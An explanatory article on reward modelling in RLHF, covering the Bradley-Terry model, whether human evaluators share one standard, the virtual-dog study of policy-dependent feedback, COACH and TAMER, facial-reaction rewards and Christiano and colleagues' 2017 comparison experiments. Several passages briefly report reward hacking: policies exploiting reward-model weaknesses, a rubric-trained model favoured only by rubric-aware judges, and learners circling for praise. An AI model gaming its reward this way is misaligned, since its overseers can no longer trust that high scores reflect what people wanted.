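# Reward modelling without a ground-truth reward, and whether human evaluators share one standard

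## Reward models and the assumption of one shared standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for what they want. Most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, for example, but few could give a formula for that preference. RLHF turns these judgements into a numerical reward, then adjusts the system until its answers receive higher rewards. Companies have used it to train chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, since 2022.

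Evaluators, the people whose feedback is used in training (also called annotators, labellers or raters), often disagree. RLHF usually treats their disagreement as random error around one reward that they all share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) spell out the assumption that the same hidden preference mechanism produces every judgement, whoever gives it. They add that real evaluators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency.

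### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to tell her flatmate that she is moving out. Answer A is a three-sentence message, ready to send. Answer B is longer. It recommends talking in person, offers an opening line and reminds her to check the notice period in the lease.

The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action or answer. A language model's policy gives every possible answer a probability. A reward function gives each answer a number, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to make that number as large as possible. RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people, then trains it in three steps.

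1. Evaluators compare. They see A and B side by side and pick one, and they do the same for many other questions.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts these human judgements. They commonly take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the number up for chosen answers and down for rejected ones.
3. The policy writes answers to further questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No evaluator has to read these new answers.

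In the third step, the policy may learn to produce answers that score well but that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

A choice in the first step also shows only that one answer is better than the alternative on the screen, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Both answers may be wrong, or both right.

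### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. If A scores 1.405 and B scores 1.000, the gap is 0.405. Since e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1/(1 + 0.667) is about 0.60, the model predicts a 60/40 split in favour of A. A gap of 2.2 predicts a 90/10 split.

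Fitting reverses the same calculation. If 60 of 100 judgements favour A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), which is 0.405 again. If 90 favour A, it is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The gap therefore measures how one-sided the choices were, not how strongly the evaluators felt. If 90 of 100 evaluators mildly prefer A, the gap is larger than if 60 of 100 strongly prefer it.

Adding 100 to both scores gives A 101.405 and B 101.000, but the gap is still 0.405 and every prediction stays the same. Only score differences are identifiable, meaning that enough comparison data can determine them. The added constant may even differ from one prompt to the next, so if an answer about the flatmate scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, comparison data alone does not establish that the flatmate answer is better. This does not harm training, since the policy only has to choose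 among answers to the same prompt, and a constant raises all of their scores equally.

Training can turn a small reward gap into a large difference in how often the policy gives each answer. Liu and colleagues' formula for the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e to the power r/τ, where τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B are the only possible answers and are equally probable at the start, the policy trained with τ = 1 gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the evaluators. With τ = 0.1, the gap of 0.405 becomes 4.05, the odds rise to about 57 to 1, and the policy gives A 98 per cent of the time. This is a good result if the 40 judgements for B were slips, but if they came from people who wanted something else from the answer, training has almost entirely removed what they wanted.

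### Tasks with and without a ground-truth reward

Some tasks have a ground-truth reward, a reward function that exists independently of the feedback and that developers can use to check a learned one. In a video game, it is the score. For a mathematical proof, it can be whether a proof checker accepts the proof. For code, it can be whether the code passes a unit test, a small program that runs the code and compares its output with the expected output. Most of the 2017 experiments that used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots had such a score to check against.

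The question about the flatmate has no ground-truth reward. One could ask the user a month later how it went, but a user who wanted the matter over quickly and one who wanted to stay friends would grade the same outcome differently. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert makes the same distinction between things that can be checked, such as a maths answer or a passing test, and judgements such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. A single request can involve both. If the user had asked for a message of under 60 words, a program could count the words but not judge the tact.

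A checkable reward covers only what the checker checks. Code can pass its tests and still be unreadable, and a system can pass them without solving the problem. When training the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers gave a software agent a yes-or-no reward based on hidden tests. They also deleted all later versions of the code from each task so that the agent could not copy the official fix.

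RLHF took its optimisation methods from fields that normally had a ground-truth measure of success. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces them to control theory, where a quantity to be minimised, such as energy use, stays the same from one measurement to the next. When the target is human preference, the main remaining check is whether the reward model predicts judgements held back from training. Published reward models of that period agreed with people on roughly 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. Without a ground-truth reward, researchers cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from careless evaluators, a poor reward model or evaluators who want different things.

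### Where human preferences enter training now

Much of the reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026 uses rewards other than human feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two alternatives: verifiable rewards, which a program checks, and rubrics, which are written grading criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. With a rubric for the flatmate question, the judge might check whether the answer gives a moving date, stays polite and mentions the lease.

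Human comparisons still have a separate role in this mixture. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA ran a stage of checkable rewards, then a stage of RLHF, then checkable rewards again. The reward model for the RLHF stage was trained on two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer3 and votes from the public comparison site Arena, along with synthetic safety data. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, it takes both answers as input, generates reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses, then rates each from 1 to 5 and the pair from 1 to 6. Training rewards it for ratings close to the recorded ones. NVIDIA's formula labels the recorded ratings "ground-truth", but human ratings are the feedback itself and cannot serve as an independent check on it. The model also receives no information about who judged the answers, so it keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that evaluators share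 one standard.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* keeps an RLHF stage for chat. It also mixes RLHF data into the training for instruction-following and factual accuracy, to keep answers in line with human preferences. The paper reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Human preferences can also shape the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human choices between research reports to train a model that writes grading criteria for each query. Written criteria are easier to inspect than a bare score, but they can leave out what readers care about. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

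Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this depends on human judgements. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could describe either kind.

### Two questions inside one split

The earlier 60 judgements for A and 40 for B, each from a different person, could arise in two ways. Every evaluator might lean slightly towards A and choose it six times in ten, or 60 of them might always choose A and 40 always choose B. In both cases the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.405, and two evaluators picked at random from a large population would disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The two cases differ only when the same people judge the same pair again. Evaluators who lean slightly would reverse their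 choice 48 per cent of the time, while those with a fixed choice never would.

The claim that feedback reflects one shared reward combines two assumptions, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that a person's standard is fixed, so her judgement of A against B does not depend on the day, the wording or how the system has lately been behaving. The second is that different people have the same standard. Evaluators may each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Their judgements may also vary in the same way, for instance if all of them favour whichever answer appears first.

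The theoretical justification for using a single number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions (among them that she can compare any two options, and that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), then one utility function represents them. The theorem concerns one person and gives no rule for combining the preferences of several. Lambert argues that in RLHF essentially none of its conditions hold even for the individual. That may well be right, but it may matter little in practice if the departures are small compared with ordinary carelessness, and their size would have to be measured.

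### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis, called one reward plus noise or the shared latent model, is that a single unobserved scoring rule, with random error, explains everyone's judgements. Some evaluators can still be more careful than others. Liu and colleagues describe a common version that multiplies the gap between the scores of options A and B by a reliability number β (beta) for each person. If A scores 0.405 higher, an evaluator with β = 1 picks A 60 per cent of the time, one with β = 5.4 about 90 per cent, and one with β = 0 half the time. Anyone with a positive β picks A more often than B, so the model cannot account for a careful evaluator who consistently picks B. Where the model holds, more judgements or better evaluators can resolve disagreement.

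Under the second hypothesis, people respond to the same features of an answer but weight them differently. Suppose answer A has one unit of brevity and no warmth, and answer B has one unit of warmth and no brevity. An evaluator who values brevity at 2 and warmth at 1 gives A a lead of 1 and picks it 73 per cent of the time. An evaluator with the opposite weights picks A 27 per cent of the time. If equal numbers of both kinds are pooled, the choices split 50/50. A single reward model would then give the two answers the same score, although almost nobody in the pool values them equally.

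The third possibility is that evaluators fall into a few distinct groups, perhaps by culture or profession, each with its own scoring rule. One group's rule may depend on features that the others ignore. A reward model fitted to everyone's judgements would be biased towards whichever group supplied the most.

The fourth hypothesis is that people often have no stable preference before they are asked. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. Lambert and colleagues give two reasons to take this hypothesis seriously. The way a screen displays options influences which one people choose, and judging many examples in a row may shift an evaluator's preferences, though training treats each judgement as independent. If people have no stable preference, adding evaluators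 would not help, since their average would still depend on how the developers asked the question.

The hypotheses predict different patterns.

| Hypothesis | One evaluator judges the same pair again | Different evaluators judge the same pair |
|---|---|---|
| One reward plus noise | Reverses at random, mostly when the scores are close | Disagree about as often as equally reliable evaluators disagree with themselves |
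| Shared features, personal weights | Reverses less often than two evaluators disagree | Disagree in ways that their earlier choices predict |
| Distinct groups | Reverses less often than members of different groups disagree | Disagree more across groups than within them |
| No stable preference | Changes with order, wording or preceding questions | Shift together when the presentation changes |

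More than one of these can be true at once. The same evaluator may have a settled view on rudeness and none on whether a reply should use bullet points. If people differ in lasting ways, developers cannot decide what to train on through better estimation alone. Liu and colleagues list four candidates: an average over everyone, a separate target for each subgroup, a personal target for each user, or some robust compromise. With the last pair of numbers above, the average is a tie, which few evaluators would recognise as their view.

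## The virtual dog experiment: what human praise and reactions measure

If a person's standard is fixed and her feedback reflects it directly, she should give the same action in the same situation the same feedback, regardless of how the system behaved before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. People tended to praise a mediocre step if the dog had been doing badly, and to scold the same step if it had been doing as well or better. The researchers called such feedback policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with how the learner has been behaving.

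In this kind of training, a person watches a robot or game character and rates each action as it happens, whereas evaluators of chat assistants usually compare two finished answers.

### The dog on the grid

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited evaluators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each evaluator had to train a dog to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. The researchers told evaluators that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles. Alright dogs avoided green but took a detour that began with a move to the left. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided green.

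After every step, the evaluator set a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Labels marked punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats). The slider always started at "Do Nothing", which counted as zero.

Each dog made the trip three times. On the first two trips it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the evaluator's group. On the third, every dog took the alright detour. The researchers had programmed all the moves in advance, so the feedback didn't affect what the dog did. They compared the ratings of the first step of the third trip, which was the same move from the same tile in all three groups.

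| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The ratings differed across the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests, ratings from the group with bad dogs differed from those of each other group (p < 0.01, corrected for multiple comparisons), but ratings from the groups with alright and good dogs did not differ detectably.

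The evidence is stronger for a difference between groups than for the claim that people actively praised the improved bad dog. The mean of 9.8 is well below the median of 24, so some evaluators in that group must have given clearly lower ratings than the rest. The test against zero was also one-sided, and a two-sided test with the same Z would give a p-value of about 0.09.

The study is also limited to one step of one task, and the paper does not give the number of evaluators. Each evaluator trained only one kind of dog, so the researchers did not observe anyone switching from praise to scolding. They told evaluators how good the dog was, and that label may have influenced the ratings as much as the dog's behaviour did.

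### Advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the current policy would achieve on average from the same situation:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the policy, s is the situation and a is the action. Q is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. V is the expected total reward if the learner follows its policy from the start, so V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner picks each action under that policy.

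Suppose a learner has three actions available, worth 0, 5 and 10. For simplicity, assume its later behaviour stays the same, so these values do not change as it learns which action to choose.

| What the learner usually does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
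| Takes the worst and the best equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action has an advantage of +5 for a learner that always takes the worst action and −5 for one that always takes the best. A fixed reward function gives the middle action only one number in this situation, so it cannot match both values.

The advantage of the best action falls from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it. This may explain why evaluators in several earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, though MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could also explain it.

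The dog experiment only partly fits this account. For the alright detour, advantage predicts a positive rating after bad behaviour, a negative rating after good behaviour, and zero after alright behaviour, because the dog has not changed. The evaluators who had seen alright behaviour gave −18.3, not zero. Perhaps they had already rated two detours, expected the dog to have learned something and marked it down for making no progress, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The results therefore give stronger support to the general claim that feedback depends on past behaviour than to the advantage formula.

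### Ratings and comparisons

Policy-dependent ratings can distort a reward model whose only inputs are the situation and the action. Suppose evaluators rate the middle action 90 times early in training, at +5, and 10 times late in training, at −5, for an average of +4. The best action is rare early and common late, so they rate it 10 times early, at +10, and 90 times late, at 0, for an average of +1. A reward model fitted to these ratings would score the middle action above the best one, although no evaluator thought it was better.

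Comparisons would avoid this particular error. In every row of the table, the best action is 5 ahead of the middle one and 10 ahead of the worst, because V is the same for all actions in a given situation and cancels out. The Bradley-Terry model uses only these differences. If an evaluator compares two answers about telling a flatmate, her expectations of the assistant raise or lower her opinion of both equally.

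The problem remains for ratings of single answers, such as thumbs-up data from chatbot users. It can also return when people compare video clips that start from different situations. Researchers have since proposed that regret, a measure related to advantage, explains such comparisons.

### Training on praise: COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training algorithm around their proposal and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The critic then computes how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted, which is an estimate of the advantage. If people already give feedback in the form of an advantage, the algorithm needs no critic, so COACH uses the person's numerical feedback in place of the critic's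 estimate.

1. The learner observes its situation and picks an action according to its policy's probabilities.
2. The evaluator gives a number, f. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the real-time version of COACH matches f to an action from slightly earlier.
3. COACH works out which small change in the policy's parameters would make that action more probable.
4. It makes that change if f is positive and the opposite change if f is negative. The size of the change depends on the size of f. If the evaluator gives no feedback, the policy stays as it is.

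In symbols, with θ for the parameters and α for a step size, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient ∇π is the change described in step 3. Dividing by the action's current probability keeps common actions from gaining more just because the learner takes them more often and so receives more feedback on them. The real-time version also keeps a fading record of recent changes, so that one piece of praise can strengthen several earlier actions.

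In the example with three actions, the learner at first almost always takes the worst action. When it tries the middle action, it receives +5, and COACH improves the policy by making that action more probable. Later, when the learner favours the best action, the middle action receives −5, and COACH improves the policy by making it less probable.

If the human feedback f equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This condition is demanding because the advantage depends on the learner's policy, which an evaluator can only estimate by watching. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) notes that in tests with simulated feedback, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind each algorithm assumed.

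TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is closer to the reward models of RLHF. It learns to predict the evaluator's rating of each action by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not plan further ahead, because it assumes that the evaluator has already considered the consequences. It also assumes that ratings do not depend on the learner's current policy.

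MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, which added up to a large rating, and then trained it to approach the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The reward was smaller than the rating TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction below its prediction for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

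They also compared the algorithms on five robot behaviours. COACH learned all five, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three, including following the ball, but failed on the two that required combining simpler skills. The comparison was a demonstration rather than an impartial test, since the only evaluator was one of the paper's co-authors and used the feedback strategies COACH was designed to support.

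Another algorithm, Advise, from 2013, treats each piece of feedback as a label of "right" or "wrong" that the evaluator gets correct with probability C. Zhang and colleagues give its formula for the probability that an action is good:

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If an evaluator approves of the middle action three times early in training and disapproves of it three times later, Δ is zero and P is 0.5. Advise would then treat her feedback as uninformative, even if every label was correct relative to what the learner could do at the time.

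### Praise as a message

In standard reinforcement learning, the learner tries to accumulate reward. Suppose an owner wants a dog to go indoors and gives it a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. The dog can get more biscuits by walking back and repeating the path than by going in. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward.

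In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran experiments that used such loops to find out what people mean by praise. Someone who thinks of praise as an incentive should avoid creating loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them, while someone who uses praise to mean "that was the right move" has no reason to worry about them.

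The grid had nine tiles, with the dog at the bottom left, the house at the top right and a forbidden garden on four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route was up, up, right, right. In the first experiment, 39 evaluators rated every possible move, each made by a different dog, and the ratings from 36 of them produced at least one loop. The researchers also asked the evaluators how a dog would weigh scolding against praise, and 25 of the 39 thought that a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to nothing at all.

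The largest loop went up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden. If correct moves earn +1 and wrong moves −1, the dog earns +3 on the path, −2 in the garden and +1 for leaving it, for a net reward of 2. The evaluators' actual ratings, on a scale from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats), gave an average net reward of 1.20.

Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 180 evaluators each, in which the ratings trained real learning algorithms. Some algorithms sought as much reward as possible, while others treated each rating as evidence of what the evaluator wanted. Evaluators taught both kinds to stay on the path, but they were far less successful at getting the reward-seeking learners to complete the route, because these learners kept circling for praise. The evaluators did not reduce their praise for the moves these learners were exploiting. The task was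 feasible, since simulated teachers that rewarded only arrival, and punished entering the garden or walking backwards, eventually taught it to every algorithm.

These loops also show that human praise does not exactly match advantage. If people rated moves by their advantage for an unchanging policy, a step away from the house would lose as much reward as the step towards it had gained, so a round trip would earn nothing overall. In another experiment, the dog made the trip perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for its correct moves on the way to the house fell, as it would if people were rating advantage, but it was still about 0.4 on the same scale afterwards, when the advantage would have been zero.

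An earlier study had found that people used a reward signal for several purposes at once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by sending her positive and negative messages. People could attach a message to an object, and the instructions described these messages as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions included that state, so they were apparently telling Sophie what to pick up next. A standard algorithm would treat the message as approval of her last action.

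On average, 69.8 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most people leaned towards positive feedback even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Rewards per action also increased over the first three quarters, whereas they would have declined if people had been rewarding advantage. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Their feedback did depend on the learner, but in this case it depended on whether she seemed to be responding to it.

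Evaluators with the same goal can also use different rules for giving feedback. Ho and colleagues grouped the ratings from their first experiment and found that 15 of the 39 evaluators rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, while another 16 mostly rewarded any move onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. All but five of those 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so few of them can have misunderstood it. Evaluators can also mean different things by giving no feedback. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which researchers changed that meaning by changing the instructions. Disagreement between evaluators' ratings is therefore weak evidence that they want different things.

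### EMPATHIC: decoding facial reactions

People also react to a system's behaviour without trying to teach it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to recover a reward from facial expressions and head movements. They first showed people a system performing a task with a known reward, and trained a neural network to predict the reward from the viewers' reactions. The network then estimated rewards from the reactions of people watching a system that received no reward of its own, and the system used these estimates to improve. The network receives no information about the task, so researchers can try it on a different one.

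For the first stage, the researchers built a game called Robotaxi, in which a bus earns 6 points for picking up a passenger and loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three rounds each. The researchers paid or fined them according to the bus's score, so that their preferences would match the game's reward function. They told participants only that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes". The bus kept switching at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars.

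The network then had to rank the three events from best to worst using faces alone. It did better than chance on rounds held back from training (p = 0.0024), but these rounds came from the same 17 people as the training data. The task was hard for humans too, and only one of the six researchers who tried it did significantly better than chance. Smiles were common but did not strongly indicate either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 were also hard to tell apart.

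Cui and colleagues informally tested the network on new people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they recruited ten friends and ran the sessions at home, without payment or a practice round. The bus updated its estimate of the reward from each friend's live reactions. It earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions, and by the end of seven it favoured a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. This is encouraging but limited evidence that one network can interpret many people's facial expressions.

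The researchers also tested the network on a new task with 14 of the original participants, who watched a robot arm sort objects, with points for putting cans in a recycling bin. Averaged across participants, the network's scores ranked eight arm movements in an order that correlated with the correct order at 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The study did not test new people on a new task.

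Cui and colleagues also tried to predict advantage from the same faces, but the networks did no better than always guessing the average. Advantage changes at every step, so two almost identical moments of video can have different labels, whereas passengers and collisions are further apart in time. The researchers suspected that this caused the failure, so the result does not show that facial reactions track reward instead.

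### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have more data on feedback during training but do not repeat the dog experiment's controlled comparison. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed ratings from 50 evaluators, who had each watched systems learn three video games for five or ten minutes per game. They plotted short stretches of play so that visually similar ones appeared close together, and found that neighbouring points often had very different ratings. They attributed this to changing expectations, since an evaluator might reward a system for exploring at first, then penalise the same behaviour once she expects it to head for the goal.

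The plots show that the ratings are inconsistent, but not why. They colour each point by its rating, not by when the evaluator gave it, so a lapse of attention would look the same as a change of expectations. An image-recognition network can also represent two stretches of play as similar when they differ in a way that matters to a person.

Ji and Chen solve this problem by turning ratings into comparisons. They take ten consecutive stretches of play, covering five seconds in total, and compare every pair, which gives 45 comparisons. They assume that the evaluator's expectations stay roughly constant over those five seconds. The higher-rated stretch in each pair counts as preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, which counts as a tie. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. Any expectation that shifts all ten ratings equally cancels out.

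They report that this worked better than predicting the raw ratings when an evaluator's feedback was good. Combining many evaluators' reward models by vote worked well across the whole group and, on the harder games, beat a reward designed by experts. But all the evaluators were judging the same games, so a vote could remove their errors without having to settle a dispute about what the system should do.

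Other researchers have extended EMPATHIC's approach from faces to brain activity. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to guide a robot. For several participants, the robot eventually performed about as well as one with a detailed hand-written reward, even though the system decoded the signals with only moderate accuracy. An imperfect signal can therefore be useful, but the robot's task again had a goal set in advance.

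The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) extends the lesson of COACH beyond human feedback. It concludes that any training signal that measures behaviour against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. Some automatic signals that encourage exploration have this property.

### A changing signal and a fixed goal

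The dog experiment shows that people's feedback does not directly measure a fixed reward. People could still have a fixed goal, because advantage is itself calculated from a reward function. In the example with three actions, the actions' values stayed at 0, 5 and 10, and only the learner's average changed. Someone who knew that average could add it to the middle action's advantage and recover its value of 5, since +5 plus 0 and −5 plus 10 both equal 5.

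Cui and colleagues built this distinction into their model. They assume that a person's reward function stays the same over time, while her reactions also depend on what she thinks the system is doing. Their network does not account for changes in expectations, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

An evaluator with a fixed goal can therefore give ratings that seem to show no stable preference. When the researchers change the dog's history, a whole group's ratings may rise or fall together, even if every evaluator wants the same thing throughout. Two evaluators with the same goal may also disagree about a step because only one saw the dog's earlier mistakes. Collecting more ratings would not fix either problem unless the reward model also received information about the learner's past behaviour.

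The dog experiment could not have revealed instability in people's goals, because the researchers told everyone what the dog should do. Stronger evidence would come from people who choose their own standard and judge the same options more than once. If someone prefers A to B one day and B to A another, with the same information about the learner both times, the reversal cannot be explained by a shift in their expectations that affects both options equally.

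## Atari games and backflips: inferring a hidden reward from comparisons

In the dog experiment, people rated one action at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people compare two short video clips, because they had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They used RLHF to train policies on these comparisons. For most tasks, they hid the ground-truth reward from the learner and used it to check the result.

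### Three processes at once

The learners played Atari games or controlled simulated robots while three processes ran side by side.

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to an evaluator. She picks the better clip, calls them equally good or says that she can't compare them.
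3. The reward model learns to predict all the evaluator's choices so far, and the policy then trains on the updated predictions.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of play, and a clip's score is the sum of those numbers. Christiano and colleagues put these scores into the Bradley-Terry model and trained the reward model to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln \hat{P}(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat{P}(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

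The sum runs over all pairs that the evaluator could compare. P̂(1 ≻ 2) is the predicted chance that she prefers the first clip. The weights μ are 1 and 0 if she chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if she chose the second, and a half each for a tie. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave her chosen clip a 90 per cent chance, and 2.30 if it gave that clip only 10 per cent.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts almost no mistakes when one clip is far better than the other, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that an evaluator answers at random. This changes each predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which cannot exceed 95 per cent. If P is 99.9 per cent for one clip and the evaluator picks the other, the pair adds about 3.0 to the loss instead of 6.9, so a single mistake has less influence on the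 reward model.

The adjustment covers only random mistakes. If all evaluators misjudge a certain kind of clip in the same direction, the reward model learns the mistake as a preference.

### Tasks with a known score

For the tasks with a known reward, most of the evaluators were paid contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically spent three to five seconds comparing each pair of clips. The researchers compared the results with those from synthetic feedback, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

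On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons worked about as well as 350 to 700 synthetic ones, depending on the task. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons per game usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of their work may explain the gap. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

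Human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, a learner that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. Evaluators tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, even before the car had earned points, and the resulting policy outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

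The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and it had learned only from clips of early play, which did not cover situations the policy reached later. The feedback was synthetic, so human error cannot have caused the failure.

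### Judging a backflip by watching

The researchers then trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to do backflips. They had no reward function for this and gave the feedback themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. They also used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars.

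The researchers had no score for these results, so they could judge them only by watching. That works quite well for a backflip, since most people can recognise one. It would work less well for a graceful backflip, because viewers might disagree about what counts as graceful. The backflip shows that comparisons can convey a goal that is hard to write as a formula. But the same small group chose the goal, gave the feedback and judged the outcome, so the experiment does not test whether different evaluators share a standard.

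### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people judge a clip by the total reward collected within it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the partial return. They argue that people also consider how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip. That would explain why evaluators rewarded a car for catching up with another.

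Suppose a delivery van is four steps from its destination and every step gives a reward of -1. In clip A the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | Steps left at the end | Best total from start to destination | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 6 | −8 | 4 |

Both clips have the same partial return, so that model predicts a 50/50 split, although B leaves the van in a worse position. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If the outcome of each action is certain, the formula is

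$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

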